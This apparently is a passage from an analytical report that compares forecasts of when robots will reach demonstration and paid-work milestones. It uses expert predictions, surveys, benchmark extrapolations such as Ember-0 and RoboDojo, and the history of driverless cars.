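Wang quickly brought his forecast forward. In August 2026 he defined the "ChatGPT moment" for robots as the point when a robot given instructions, for example by voice, can cope with about 80% of unfamiliar settings. 极客前线阵地's *ChatGPT机器人何时能完成80%家庭任务？* (2026) reports that he expected this in two to three years at best and five to ten at worst. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra two weeks later. 胡's *GPT-7可能将具身智能问题打穿”，机器人爆发会提前到来吗？* (2026) reports that by 12 October he thought the turning point might be only one or two years away, and that GPT-7, if released in 2027, might solve the problem outright. In the same speech, he said robots still didn't generalise well and weren't efficient enough.

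Wang's evidence for the GPT-7 claim is thin. 数智前线 reports that a Unitree robot controlled by GPT-6 Astra could find a palette, change paints and clean its brushes without any extra training. That is a good sign, but painting tolerates mistakes. Wang also has a commercial interest, since Unitree is best known for robot bodies and would benefit if it could rent a capable model from OpenAI to control them.

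Jia Peng, a cofounder of the Chinese robot company 至简动力, agrees that Astra understands space well, but thinks it can't yet do productive work. He expects a "Claude Code moment", when robots become as useful at work as coding agents, in three to five years. Xiang Shaoqing, a cofounder of the robot-hand maker Sharpa, spoke of robots entering ordinary homes in perhaps ten years.

Jensen Huang of Nvidia said in March 2025 that humanoids would be in wide use in factories in less than five years. Figure's Brett Adcock gave an earlier date for a much smaller step, saying in February 2025 that the company would begin early tests in homes that year.

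*AI 2027*, a scenario Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, is the best-known forecast of a robot economy. In it, AI systems take over AI research during 2027, and factories start mass-producing robots in 2028, once superhuman AI can design the robots and direct the work.

| Forecaster | Event | Date | Closest standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang | A robot tidies a room on instruction | End of 2026 or 2027, if progress is fast | Demonstration |
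| Wang | A robot copes with most unfamiliar settings | October 2027 to October 2028 | Demonstration, in a strict form |
| Jia | Robots do productive work | 2029 to 2031 | Paid work |
| Huang | Humanoids in wide use in factories | Before March 2030 | Paid work, but in places built for machines |
| Brooks | An expensive robot that can get around almost any US home | Not before 2030 | Paid work |
| Brooks | An affordable one | Not before 2035 | Paid work that has become common |
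| *AI 2027* | Factories mass-produce robots for a robot economy | 2028 | Economic |

Forecasts for the same standard mostly fall within a few years of each other. Wang's October dates for the "ChatGPT moment" overlap with Altman's from July, and Jia, Huang and Brooks all expect paid work from robots around 2030. *AI 2027* is the exception. It predicts that robots will transform the economy before the other forecasters expect them to be of much use. Its date depends on superhuman AI arriving first, so someone who doubts that can reject the date without disagreeing about robots.

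### Brooks's scorecard

Brooks published a table of dated predictions on 1 January 2018 and has scored it every year since. In January 2026, he concluded that his predictions had held up well but had been "a little too optimistic" overall, although many readers had thought him very pessimistic when he made them.

Brooks predicted that before 2028 no robot would help elderly people with several physical tasks, such as getting out of bed and washing, and no deployed robot would carry a package from a vehicle to just inside the front door. In July 2026, he marked both predictions as correct eighteen months early because he had seen no convincing demonstration of either ability. He also predicted that dexterous robot hands would not be generally available before 2030.

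His record is impressive, but the form of these predictions makes them easier to get right. "Not before 2028" is correct if nothing happens, and most new products arrive late. Naming the year each robot will appear would be much harder. He also marked the two predictions a few weeks before GPT-6 Astra came out. Still, to prove him wrong, a better model would have to lead to a tested and approved care robot by the end of 2027, which seems very unlikely.

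### Surveys and forecasting questions

In 2016 Katja Grace and colleagues asked several hundred machine-learning researchers when machines would be able to do various tasks. The typical respondent saw a 50% chance that a machine would fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop employee by about 2022. Robots still can't do this. Dyna's robot, which folded only napkins, worked at about 60% of a person's speed in 2025.

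When Grace's team ran a larger survey in 2023, researchers predicted that machines would take more than a decade to be able to wire a new house, and even longer to solve a famous mathematical problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. An OpenAI system solved one of those, the Navier–Stokes problem, in 2026, and no robot is close to wiring a house. The researchers had the order wrong, and could have predicted it correctly from Moravec's paradox, the observation that physical skills are often harder to automate than abstract reasoning.

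More than 100 researchers were asked about Astra in a more recent, less formal poll at IROS, a large robotics conference held in Pittsburgh in autumn 2026. According to 数智前线, about a third thought robotics research was finished, but the largest group saw large models as tools. The respondents may not have been typical of the field, and "finished" has no date or test attached.

Forecasting sites do write down a test for each question. One of the most popular questions on Metaculus is when the first general AI system will be announced, and a single system must pass four tests to count. One is to assemble a detailed model car from written instructions, given suitable robot hardware. The others cover conversation, exam questions and programming. The crowd's date is therefore for a system that passes all four, and a robot-only model like π0.7 couldn't qualify even if it built the car perfectly.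 The date shouldn't be read as a forecast for useful robots. A robot that tidies a kitchen well would be useful even if it couldn't pass the car test because it was unable to fit a two-millimetre wheel nut.

### Extending the Ember-0 results

Forecasters can also estimate a date by extrapolating measured progress. On Ember-0, XDOF's set of 16 tasks on physical arms, GPT-6 Astra succeeded 19.6% of the time and GPT-6.2 Astra 41.2% two months later. Adding another 21.6 percentage points every two months would give an impossible 106% after six months, so forecasters usually extrapolate the *log-odds*. For a success rate p, the log-odds are ln(p/(1 − p)), which has no upper limit.

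The log-odds of 19.6% are −1.41 and those of 41.2% are −0.36, a rise of about 1.06. In other words, the ratio of successes to failures nearly tripled. If it does so again every two months, the result is as follows:

| Date | Success on one task | Ten such tasks in a row without a failure |
|---|---|---|
| November 2026 | 41% | about 0.01% |
| January 2027 | 67% | 2% |
| March 2027 | 85% | 20% |
| May 2027 | 94% | 56% |
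| July 2027 | 98% | 81% |
| September 2027 | 99.3% | 93% |

This calculation is too weak to support its forecasts that a robot would easily pass a ten-task demonstration by spring and exceed Figure's 99% target at BMW by September.

A straight line fits any two points, so the fit is no evidence that progress is steady. With 480 attempts per model, chance in the trials could put the March figure anywhere from about 74% to 92%, even if the true pace never changed.

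The improvement was also uneven across tasks. Picking up bread with tongs accounted for 5 of the 21.6 points, and because that task is already at 90%, it can add only 0.6 of a point more. Further progress has to come from the other tasks, and the last ones left will probably be the hardest.

The pace may not last. Playground, which rates robot policies across many benchmarks, found that language models' robot ratings used to follow their coding skill closely. But GPT-6.2 Astra rates 382 points higher than its coding scores predict, on a scale where a 400-point increase multiplies the odds of beating a rival by ten. Playground believes the leading companies have begun training their models specifically for robots. If so, part of the jump may be a one-off gain from adding that training. Or the companies may have only just started, in which case the pace could continue for a while.

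The largest problem is that Ember-0 doesn't test whether a robot can do a job. Its tasks are short and done on a table with XDOF's staff nearby, and a high score would show only that the robot can do those 16 tasks. Jim Fan, who leads robotics research at Nvidia, said that switching his laboratory's robot software to GPT-6.2 Astra raised scores on every benchmark to about 99% overnight, according to 数智前线. No factory changed its plans as a result. 新浪科技 reported that Astra still scored zero for manipulation in the job scenes of Robots' Last Exam.

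量子位 reports that the average wait for a prediction fell by a third, from 15 seconds with GPT-6 Astra to 10.1 seconds with GPT-6.2 Astra. If it keeps falling by a third every two months, in about February 2028 it will reach half a second, which is roughly how often π0.7 starts a new chunk. This estimate also rests on two data points.

### Longer records of progress

*How Much Has Embodied AI Progressed?* (Yang, Goh and colleagues, 2026) used far more data, with 44 policies released since December 2022 and nearly 400,000 trials on four simulated benchmarks. Policies are often tested on different benchmarks, so the paper uses a method from exam boards to put them on one scale. The method assigns each policy a capability and each task a difficulty, and the odds of success are the capability divided by the difficulty. If the capability is twice the difficulty, the odds are two to one, which gives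 an expected score of 67%. Policies tested on several benchmarks link the scales together.

To check the method, they hid a policy's results on one benchmark and predicted them from its results on the others. The predicted average was off by 6.8 percentage points, compared with 11.9 for assuming the policy would match the other policies.

They express capability in Elo points, as in chess, where a 400-point gain multiplies the odds of winning by ten. Until June 2026 the best policy gained about 70 points a year, which raises its odds of success on a given task by half. Since then the rate has been 730 points a year, which would multiply those odds by 67. The change also appears in ordinary scores. On one benchmark with randomised scenes, the best average stayed at 46% for more than a year, then rose to 76% between August and October.

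If this pace holds, the best policy will *saturate* RoboDojo, the hardest of the four benchmarks, in about September 2027, with a likely range from April 2027 to January 2028. Yang and colleagues count a benchmark as saturated when the best policy's expected score is at least 50% on nine-tenths of the tasks. Reaching that threshold would not make robots capable, because the policy would still fail about half the time on the hardest of those tasks.

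Getting from there to reliability takes longer. Raising the expected score on such a task from 50% to 90% requires multiplying the odds by nine, a gain of 382 points, which takes about six months at the recent pace. The table extends this calculation and adds the average pace of all 44 policies since 2022, 171 points a year.

| Expected score on one of the harder RoboDojo tasks | At the pace since June 2026 | If progress slowed to the average pace after September 2027 |
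|---|---|---|
| 50% | September 2027 | September 2027 |
| 90% | March 2028 | late 2029 |
| 99% | October 2028 | 2032 |
| 99.9% | May 2029 | 2034 |

All of this is in simulation and includes partial credit, so full success on real robots would probably come later. But the trend leaves out Claude Fable 5.2, which scored 65% on RoboDojo in November, compared with 42% for the best policy in the analysis, so the fast pace could be an underestimate. The trend is also unreliable because it rests on only a few months of releases, starting in June, and extends three years from there.

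Performance also depends on the kind of task. RoboDojo's open-ended tasks are the hardest group, and the best policy in the analysis had a less than 50% chance of success on seven of the eight. Randomising the scene made every task harder, and on one benchmark it typically lowered an expected score of 50% to 8%. The forecast is mainly about open-ended requests in unprepared places, so the average score overstates how close robots are to fulfilling it.

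Playground's numbers come partly from physical robots. In RoboDojo's trials on real arms, the best language model completes one in ten of the hardest tasks, and each completed task takes about 30 minutes and costs about $115. Playground projects that a year from now the best system would complete about nine in ten, in 3 minutes and for $12 each, if progress continues at the pace since September, or about a quarter at the pace of the past two years.

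In these projections, the cost per success falls only because the robot fails less often. If one attempt costs $11.50, each success costs $115 when one attempt in ten succeeds and about $13 when nine in ten do. Even a robot that never failed would cost $11.50 per task until the model became cheaper, and few people would pay that much to have a table cleared.

The two projections use the same data and differ only in how many months they cover. Under one, a demonstration in 2027 is very likely, while under the other, robots would still fail most hard tasks. Any forecast for 2027 based on a trend depends on whether this autumn was the start of a new pace or a single jump, and three months of results aren't enough to tell.

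### How long driverless cars took

Driverless cars are the closest precedent, because they also had to deal with an unpredictable world and were demonstrated convincingly long before they had customers. In 2007 the American defence research agency DARPA ran a race for driverless cars through a mock town, and six of the eleven finalists completed the course. Thirteen years later, in October 2020, Waymo opened a fully driverless service to the public in the Phoenix area. It had about 2,500 cars by late 2025.

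The interval is shorter if counted from October 2015, when Google gave a blind man a ride on public streets in Austin with nobody else in the car. The Phoenix service came five years later. If robots followed the same course after π0.5's tests in unfamiliar homes in April 2025, paid work would begin between 2030 and 2038.

Growth after the launch was slow too. Waymo served five major American cities in 2025 and planned to double that in 2026, according to Brooks's July review. He counts only one serious rival in the United States, Amazon's Zoox. Waymo also took its cars off freeways in May 2026 after several safety incidents. One accident can end a programme. General Motors suspended its driverless service, Cruise, in 2023 after a car dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had hit, and closed the service the next year.

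Driverless cars also still depend on people. Brooks describes three groups who help Waymo's cars: people who talk to passengers, people who look at camera images and tell a car what to do when its software can't resolve a situation, and gig workers who earn about $20 for jobs such as shutting a door that a passenger left open. In December 2025 a power cut in San Francisco turned off traffic lights across much of the city. Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions, but many stopped first to request confirmation, and the requests piled up until waiting cars blocked the streets.

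Robot companies that plan to have one person supervise many machines could face the same problem. If 1,000 robots all need a one-minute answer at once and 50 people are on duty, the last robot waits 20 minutes. A company can have a low average number of interventions per hour and still be short of staff when many robots need help at the same time, such as on a day when most customers have guests.

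There are good reasons to expect robots to progress more slowly than self-driving cars. Driving is a single task on roads with rules, and it mostly requires not touching anything. Dream Labs' *Zero-Shot to New Robots* (2026) also points out that a car is useful without autonomy. Millions of people produced data by driving every day, but hardly anyone wants a household robot that can't do anything by itself.

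But robots have advantages that cars lacked in 2007. A slow arm on a table can usually stop when the right action is unclear, whereas a car on a freeway can't. General-purpose models already contain everyday knowledge, such as what a dishwasher is for. Hardware has also become cheap. Dream Labs says that a pair of capable arms now costs as little as $2,000. It also rents out a model, from $3 an hour, that it says can control two-armed robots it has never seen. If that works for ordinary customers, companies won't need a large fleet before their robots become useful. These claims, however, come from the company selling the model.

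The comparison is therefore more informative about the step from demonstration to service than about the demonstration itself. Robots may well make that step in less than the five years Waymo needed, particularly in warehouses, where nobody has to share the space with them. But they would have to make it in a few months to meet the paid-work standard in 2027.

### Which way forecasts have been wrong

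In software and mathematics, progress has mostly come sooner than recent forecasts predicted. Altman himself did not expect the Navier–Stokes result so soon. Forecasts for robots have a mixed record, so robots may not also arrive earlier than people expect.

Robots have lately learned tasks sooner than forecast. Benjie Holson, the roboticist whom Brooks quotes on teleoperation, drew up a set of household challenges for humanoids, with bronze, silver and gold tasks in five categories. Physical Intelligence produced initial solutions to gold tasks in three categories and silver tasks in the other two. It trained its latest model on new recordings, using under nine hours for most tasks. Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots* says the robots beat the test in months. According to its interview, using a key and spreading peanut butter had seemed to need force sensors,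 but cameras and more demonstrations were enough.

However, those policies were often inconsistent, and each was trained on its own data. A robot that can turn a key after training on hours of recordings for that task is well ahead of most predictions from 2025, but it isn't ready for customers whose locks are different.

Forecasts of robots at work have more often been too early than too late. Musk expected thousands of useful Optimus robots by the end of 2025, researchers expected laundry-folding machines by 2022, and carmakers in the late 2010s promised driverless cars within a few years. Morgan Stanley's sales estimate for China this year was too low, while Tesla's production targets were far too high.

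A better model can improve a demonstration on the day it comes out. Paid work also needs durable hands, a safety case, a price that customers will accept and months without serious trouble, and a new model doesn't speed up most of those. The record therefore supports moving forecast dates earlier for demonstrations, but not for paid work.
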